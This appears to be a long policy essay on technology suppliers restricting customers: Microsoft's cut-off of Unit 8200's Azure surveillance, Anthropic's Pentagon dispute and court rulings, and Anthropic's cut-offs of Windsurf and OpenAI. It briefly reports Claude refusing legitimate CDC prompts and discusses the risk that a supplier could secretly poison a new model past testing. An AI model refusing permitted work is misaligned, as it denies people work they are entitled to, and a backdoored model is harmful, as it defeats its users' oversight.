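In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. A later AP story published by SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, describes internal Microsoft data that showed heavy use of AI translation and several Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence agency. The AP had also reported that the military used Azure to compile phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance, then cross-checked them with its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes.

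Microsoft (2025) responded in May that, after interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm, it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The finding covered only part of the military's computing, as Microsoft said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

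On August 6 the Guardian and two partner outlets published a more specific allegation, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that a customized, separate area of Azure allowed Unit 8200 to store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the military had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes. Microsoft said it had been unaware of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity.

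Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled specified subscriptions. Smith did not name the unit, but *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites sources who said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service.

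### What business records can reveal

Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither opened the ministry's files. The evidence Microsoft has described concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

Billing and usage data can show which subscription used a service, how heavily and in which data center, and that can be enough to cast doubt on a customer's denial. After the August article, the Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's record of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands.

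But a storage bill shows only the volume of data, which could be any kind of file. The leaked documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands by July 2025. The reporters equated this to about 200 million hours of audio, or just under 60 megabytes an hour. They said they couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Some of it could have been video or ordinary backups.

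A customer whose bills show thousands of terabytes of storage and a lot of transcription or translation is probably processing speech or text. The amount of storage may also suggest surveillance beyond suspects, since Unit 8200 could already store its suspects' calls without Azure. But the bills don't show whose calls a customer has recorded, whether a court approved the recording or whether an officer used a call to choose a target.

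Emails and meeting notes can reveal a project's purpose if someone wrote it down. Apparently, nobody had explicitly stated this project's ultimate goal in the leaked documents. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had still given executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary clear hints by telling them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Investigators who read only documents could miss hints given in conversation, and interviews help only if employees are candid.

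The second review probably found more than the first because the reporters had told Microsoft where to look. The AP had already reported surveillance on Azure in February, but the August allegations added the type of file, the country and the special arrangement with Unit 8200. Microsoft called them "additional and precise", and Smith thanked the Guardian, writing that some of its sources "had information we could not access". Outsiders had found what the supplier's own checks had missed, as they had with Huawei's processor and the teddy bear.

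### Customer privacy and enforcement

Smith said two principles guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The second principle makes the first hard to enforce, because whether an archive amounts to mass surveillance depends on what it contains.

There are good reasons for the privacy rule. Hospitals and banks could hardly keep records on Azure if Microsoft might read them whenever a newspaper made an accusation. A military would have even more reason to object. In this case, investigators who opened the files might also have had to listen to Palestinians' private calls, intruding on their privacy again.

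However, the rule protects the privacy of whoever stores the recordings but doesn't protect the people recorded. It also gives a customer that breaks the terms a good chance of avoiding detection if its bills look ordinary and nobody tells a journalist about the breach.

Microsoft could have looked for an option between reading the files and relying on bills, such as asking the ministry for a signed description of the data or for permission to have an independent expert with a security clearance inspect a sample. The ministry might well have refused, but Microsoft could then have treated the refusal as a reason to suspend service. Nothing in Microsoft's published account suggests that it proposed an inspection. An AI provider that has agreed not to store a deployer's prompts may need a similar arrangement, which would be easier to negotiate before signing the contract than during a scandal.

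Instead, Microsoft acted on incomplete evidence. It says in its final report that it reviewed the decision with ministry representatives and let them provide further information to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. Microsoft doesn't say what they replied. When only the customer can examine the evidence, it is sensible for the supplier to withhold supply until the doubts are resolved, as opioid distributors must. But a military may be unable to resolve them without disclosing secrets.

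Microsoft calls its decision a suspension, but it has published no conditions for restoring the services.

### What Microsoft left running

An Azure customer can hold many subscriptions, which are separate accounts for running and paying for services. Microsoft could therefore disable only those it had linked to surveillance. In its final report, Microsoft said it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also continued to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

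A partial cut-off suited the evidence, which concerned particular subscriptions. Ending cybersecurity work could have exposed people who had nothing to do with the surveillance. Lundbeck similarly distinguished between prisons and hospitals. But Microsoft also had a financial reason to keep the cut-off narrow. +972 Magazine reports that in 2023 the company estimated internally that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. That expected revenue also makes it unlikely that safety was a pretext for leaving.

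The partial approach has a weakness, because the same ministry controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them, and Microsoft wouldn't say. The company should be able to notice if another subscription suddenly grew by thousands of terabytes. It would have more trouble noticing if the military kept the recordings elsewhere and sent only transcripts to Microsoft's translation service, because text takes very little space and the ministry already used translation heavily.

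The legal scholar Yotam Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, asks where such a cut-off should end. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, he writes, perhaps it should also worry about the military using Word, Excel or Windows. One reasonable answer is to consider how much each product contributes to the surveillance. Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 to adapt Azure to its needs, whereas a spreadsheet adds little to a surveillance system and is easy to replace. By that standard, translating intercepted calls in bulk should be treated like storing them, and Microsoft hasn't explained how it distinguishes that use from others.

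### The transfer to another cloud

The archive had probably left Microsoft's servers before the cut-off. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had anticipated Microsoft's decision and backed up its data. Another official told the AP that the cut-off caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the Israeli military.

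The Israeli officials' claim about the damage is plausible, because seven weeks passed between the article and the cut-off and the unit could choose among several large cloud companies. But the officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the unit must have spent time and money on the transfer. Microsoft's final report mentions the planned transfer only as something the press had reported. The company's usage records would have shown whether thousands of terabytes had disappeared, so it could have told the public more.

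Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the campaign group Ekō, citing Microsoft employees, told Ireland's data protection regulator that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centers. In December 2025, the regulator confirmed it was assessing the complaint (AFP, 2025).

Microsoft could have tried to freeze the data in August. A freeze would have prevented the transfer and preserved any evidence, but it would also have blocked a military's access to its intelligence archive in wartime, based on a news report. If the archive was preventing attacks, a mistaken freeze could have led to deaths.

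Microsoft had a better opportunity in late 2021, when the head of Unit 8200 approached the company because his project was too big for the military's own servers. Before its engineers started work, Microsoft could have asked what the unit would store. Its leverage then was considerable but limited because, according to one source, the unit could have bought its own servers for much less money.

Microsoft's replacements may be harder for outsiders to oversee. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Amazon and Google have agreed to build data centers in Israel under a government program called Nimbus, which was meant to keep data stored there beyond foreign regulators' reach. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that defense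 units have moved much of their cloud computing to those two companies. The Defense Ministry reportedly wants a smaller Microsoft contract from the end of 2026, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Israel's response is milder than the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance that the Israeli military would find a substitute was close to one, and there is no sign that the surveillance shrank. Microsoft ended its own part in the program and perhaps warned other customers that it would enforce its terms against a government.

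### What the Israeli staff knew

Employees at Microsoft Israel may have known some of what headquarters did not. Globes reported in May 2026 that headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's chief, Alon Haimovich, and several managers left after the investigation. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* cites people familiar with the inquiry, who said it examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

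Their experience would have helped them understand what the customer needed, but it may also have made them reluctant to report it. The opioid settlement dealt with a similar conflict by taking decisions away from sales staff. Microsoft had a stronger reason to do the same because headquarters had refused to look at the data.

The final report of June 4, 2026, whose date comes from Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, doesn't mention the departures. It says Covington's factual findings were unchanged since September and sets out five follow-up measures:

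- better human rights checks before Microsoft signs national security contracts
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security work, for example when a project changes or a conflict develops
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean and when to raise questions
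- a way for employees to report concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish

The checks before signing could be the most useful, because a customer that still needs the service has a reason to answer questions. Microsoft had already reviewed individual requests in the weeks after October 7, when it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some and refusing others.

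The review of clearances addresses the possibility that an employee with an Israeli clearance knows what a project is for but is forbidden to tell a manager in the United States. In that case, a new reporting channel won't help unless Microsoft and the Israeli government agree on what employees may disclose.

Employees also have to trust the channel, and more than a dozen had been fired or arrested after protests over Microsoft's role in the war. None of the five measures gives Microsoft a new way to verify what a customer is storing, so it will still depend on its billing records, employees and the press.

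### Criticism of the cut-off

Hossam Nasr, one of the fired or arrested employees and an organizer of the group No Azure for Apartheid, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it affected only a few services to one unit. Six civil society groups urged Microsoft to end any involvement in the repression of Palestinians, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide*. Human Rights Watch (2025) joined other groups in questioning the scope of the review and how Microsoft applied its AI policies to the war.

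In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF and four other organizations asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its review. Six months after the final report, a coalition of legal groups was still demanding a full account, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Their complaint is fair, because Microsoft promised in August 2025 to share the review's factual findings, but its final report describes the evidence in a couple of sentences. Without more detail, neither the campaigners nor the Israeli military's defenders can judge whether Microsoft disabled the right services.

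Investors were less concerned. Microsoft's shareholders voted in December 2025 against requiring an assessment of how well its human rights checks worked.

Microsoft's terms banned mass surveillance of civilians with no exception for effective programs, so the ban applied even if the archive saved lives. The ministry had accepted those terms. Some people think the surveillance was justified, which would make the cut-off a mistake. Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks, though outsiders can't check this. The program began before October 7 and failed to prevent that day's attack, but it may have prevented others. Another officer said that when the military wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it could find an excuse in the archive.

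Berger is more worried about the precedent. He argues that companies storing a security agency's data should be extraordinarily cautious about cutting off access, because governments may otherwise stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He suggests US lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions. But he thinks courts and government agencies tend to defer to the military on security, so a technology company may be one of the few effective checks on surveillance. If the government had a say, it could use it to protect an ally's abusive surveillance program as easily as a legitimate one.

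### The permit app

The conflict between privacy and enforcement arose again over Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint with Irish regulators that included internal Microsoft files, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). The council alleged that Azure hosts critical parts of the permit system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*.

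On December 7, 2026, Ekō and the Dutch group The Rights Forum filed a similar complaint in the Netherlands. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* says they relied on a Microsoft whistleblower's technical logs, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups say the logs show that Dutch servers handle the app's security and login functions, including a requirement that permit holders send a selfie with their location when they return to the West Bank. The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies with national privacy rules.

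Microsoft replied that it takes the allegations seriously but doesn't monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons". The complainants also invoke data protection law, arguing that Microsoft should answer for processing Palestinians' personal data. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for some breaches of that law, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). A fine that large would give Microsoft a much stronger reason to find out what its customers store.

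## Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military customer, the customer moved its data elsewhere. The Pentagon punished Anthropic even though the company had not withdrawn any services. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the declaration was lawful.

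### The two forbidden uses

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its ordinary one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", as Judge Rita Lin recounts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lethal autonomous warfare roughly means letting AI choose and attack people without a human decision.

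These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or enforce the policy technically, so it had to trust the department to comply. The department seemed content with this at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that lawmakers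 had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The objection about weapons is mainly a claim about the product, so a better model could make it obsolete. An AI company has less claim to expertise on the surveillance objection, which is mostly a judgment about what the law should forbid. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

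### The ultimatum and the designation

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and essential to it, and Lin later held the contradiction against the government.

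Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

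The formal designation, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. Hegseth relied on Section 3252, which covers the department's national security systems, and Section 4713, part of a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon could hurt its supplier more than any other deployer in these cases could. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These estimates assume a much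 broader ban than the one now in force.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might "disable" Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. If Anthropic could do that, the power to cut off a customer would itself be a security risk, because commanders who relied on Claude would have to plan for the possibility that Anthropic would object and intervene.

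Anthropic submitted statements from two executives describing how the military's version of Claude works. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors, the company can't see it, change it or shut it down. A Claude model doesn't receive updates as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department approves it.

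The government offered no evidence against this account, and its position changed. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of Claude. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

| Possible interference | Could Anthropic do it? | Evidence |
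|---|---|---|
| Switch off a model in use | No | Anthropic's statements, which the government did not rebut |
| Secretly change a model in use | No | A change requires a new model, which the department must approve |
| Train a model to refuse some tasks | Yes | Government users have had requests refused |
| Hide a harmful flaw in a new model | Perhaps | The department tests new models but fears missing something |
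| Decline to supply the next model | Yes, if the contract allows it | Any supplier can do this |

The government's remaining argument was that AI models are hard to inspect, so Anthropic could in theory "poison" a new version of Claude in a way that tests would miss. This concern has some basis, because testing can't prove that a model will behave well in every situation. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so it had to argue that Anthropic in particular was untrustworthy.

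Michael gave two reasons for thinking so. First, he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Such a call would be a poor procedure in wartime, but it would have given the department more freedom by letting it do something the contract otherwise prohibited. Second, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

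So the switch that Michael described did not exist. A model on the military's systems is closer to one of TSMC's delivered chips than to the API behind a homework app. Anthropic's leverage came from the contract and from its ability to withhold better models later. That leverage could matter a great deal to a military that had come to depend on one company, but the usual protection against such dependence is a second supplier.

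Trump dealt with the operational risk more directly in June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that a presidential memo required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. Such a rule applies to every supplier, so officials don't have to decide which ones are hostile.

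### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and on March 26 Lin blocked the measures while the case continued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). Under her injunction, the department didn't have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means.

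Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Her evidence included Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael's written statement that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

She also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond first. The company's executives could have told Michael that they had no way to shut Claude down, and he might then have written a different memo.

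The designation didn't fit Section 3252 either. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had openly insisted on terms in a negotiation. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures wouldn't work, although the law required him to consider them. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The opioid distributors' settlement keeps sales staff out of decisions about pharmacies to avoid a similar conflict of interest.

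Lin concluded that the security reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, including for cybersecurity, which would be unusual if they suspected the company of sabotage.

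This is much better evidence of pretext than anyone produced about Mobileye's break with Tesla. It doesn't prove that the department's objection to the two limits was insincere. Hegseth had adopted a new policy in January and could honestly have decided that no supplier should restrict lawful operations. But that policy can't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army couldn't use Claude for payroll. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorized the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

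Anthropic lost on one point. Lin found that it had not shown that Trump exceeded his powers as president.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the use of Section 4713 separately, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear such cases. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. The judges described what was at stake for Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Fox News.

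When the same judges heard arguments in May, two of them focused on how unpredictable AI is. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box".

On September 25 the court ruled 2-1 for the government in case No. 26-1049, with Katsas writing the opinion and Rao joining it. The main legal question was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. Section 4713 covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny", another word in the definition, to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a supplier that openly limits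 what its product will do can be a supply chain risk even if its motives are good. The court looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This reasoning therefore doesn't depend on a hidden switch. The best-documented example is from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

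The majority disagreed with Lin about motive. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. They also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. They believed that weighing the risks of a new technology was the job of the president and the secretary of war.

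Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the verbs in the definition should be read together in light of that purpose. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

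Henderson's reading seems better. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover almost any AI supplier that displeased the department. Nobody disputes that the department may stop buying Claude. The majority can reply that the department also needs a way to keep an unsuitable model out of its contractors' work, but Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already include ways to deal with subcontractors.

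Because the two courts applied different laws, both rulings could take effect. The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's decision strikes down the wider ban, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

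### The terms other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. Hegseth had already ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, so OpenAI and the department's other new suppliers presumably accepted some version of it.

The agreement apparently also included technical safeguards. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, a technology news site, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. Such a layer could restrain the military more than Anthropic's contract did, because it could block requests that a contract only forbids. But it would do little if the department could override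 it for any use its own lawyers considered legal.

There may be another way to meet the military's concern. OpenAI's April contract with federal agencies generally requires the company to keep providing the service during a dispute over its usage policies. The Pentagon's own terms may differ, but a similar clause would protect an operation from sudden interruption without requiring the supplier to approve every lawful use in advance.

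The Pentagon found a substitute as easily as the Israeli military had. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month, Constantin reports. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of the two forbidden uses but could not stop the department from trying them with another model. The court documents don't establish whether it has done so. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but only a refusal by their employers could have made Anthropic harder to replace.

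### Who should set the limits

The two sides agree on more than their angry public statements suggest. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The only outside brief on the government's side came from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Joel Thayer of the institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The two sides disagree about a supplier that wants to sell to the military and also limit what it does.

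Thayer objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Amodei. If each supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to check whose model was running to know what it could be used for. A private gatekeeper's stated principles may also happen to suit its business.

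A limit of "all lawful uses" is less democratic than it sounds, however. The executive branch usually decides first what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress may take years to respond to a new technology. If Amodei is right that existing law was written without AI surveillance in mind, a program could be legal even though no legislature ever considered it. Congress could ban such surveillance, which would be better than relying on Anthropic's contract because a ban would apply to every supplier's model. Until then, a supplier's limit offers some protection, but only against the use of its own model.

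The case for letting the supplier decide is stronger for weapons. Anthropic has tested Claude extensively and knows more than most customers about how it fails. A company that believes its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for use in weapons, even to an elected government willing to take the risk. By selling it, the company might be contributing to the harm, as the United Nations uses that term. But this reason holds only while the evidence supports it, so Anthropic should be willing to say what test results would change its mind.

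Anthropic also acted more fairly than most suppliers. It set out its two limits in the contract, explained them, and offered a transition instead of a sudden exit. The real-time phone call was a worse idea, because executives would have decided individual cases under pressure and out of public view.

The designation could make other suppliers reluctant to set any conditions. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If a company can lose unrelated customers for telling the Pentagon that its model isn't ready to aim a weapon, the next company may keep quiet, which would be worse for soldiers and civilians. The threat to use the Defense Production Act went further, because carrying it out would have taken away Anthropic's choice not to sell.

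The government objects to a supplier deciding to cut off the US military, but not to cut-offs in general. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin. European governments could have the same dispute with a supplier, and they have no special law to settle it. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

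The military's most reasonable objection is that a supplier could interrupt a model already in use. A supplier can meet this objection by giving up that power. Before signing, it would name the uses it won't support and promise to keep the service running for a fixed period if the relationship ended. The military could then plan around the limits or buy from someone else. The supplier would lose most of its leverage once the model was installed, so it would have to settle the questions about weapons and surveillance while the military still wanted the contract.

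## Coding tools owned by competitors: Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic couldn't weaken a competitor by refusing the Pentagon's demands, because the Pentagon doesn't sell AI models. Motives are harder to tell apart in the market for coding tools. Windsurf and Cursor make editors in which programmers ask an AI model to write, test and correct code, and both let users choose among models from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supply some of those models and also sell their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. If either company cuts off an editor, it may be trying to prevent misuse of its model, hurt a competitor, or both.

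### Windsurf and the reported sale

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said on X that the company had received less than five days' notice. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but neither company had confirmed the deal.

Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan explained the cutoff by saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that computing power was limited and that Anthropic wanted to focus on lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

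A shortage could explain why some customer lost access, but not why that customer was Windsurf. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, it gave direct access to Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot but not to Windsurf, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025). Those three tools also competed with Claude Code, so competing with it wasn't enough to lose access. Windsurf differed from them because OpenAI was expected to own it.

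Later events support this explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead. Cognition announced that Windsurf had regained full access to the latest Claude models. Nobody had suggested that Windsurf's safeguards were the problem or announced a change to them.

The cut-off made Windsurf's product worse but didn't shut it down. Free and trial users lost direct access to the affected models, though they could still connect their own Anthropic API key, which was more expensive and less convenient. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

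Five days is very little time for a business to replace an important supplier, especially when the reason is an unconfirmed sale. But Anthropic's candor helped other deployers see that the risk lay in being bought by one of Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic had cited safety, they might have looked for a nonexistent fault in Windsurf's product, and they would have had less reason to believe Anthropic's next safety warning.

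### OpenAI's own access to Claude

Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Wired reported on August 1, 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing Claude with its own models. The tests covered coding, writing and responses to dangerous prompts, such as those about self-harm.

Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in violation of Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing services or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

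Unlike with Windsurf, Anthropic named a rule and alleged a specific breach. But it didn't publish evidence. The boundary between testing a competitor's model and learning from it is also unclear, because an engineer who finds that Claude fixes a bug better than GPT will naturally try to improve GPT.

Anthropic made an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This was sensible, because a company that wants to prevent imitation of its model should still allow independent safety tests. Later that August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Under the exception, Anthropic still decides which of OpenAI's requests count as evaluation.

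### OpenAI's case against supplying Cursor

SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and its Grok models in February 2026. In June, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reported that SpaceX would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in an all-stock deal. The purchase closed on August 14.

Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said its main reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It supported this with several claims, few of which were about safety.

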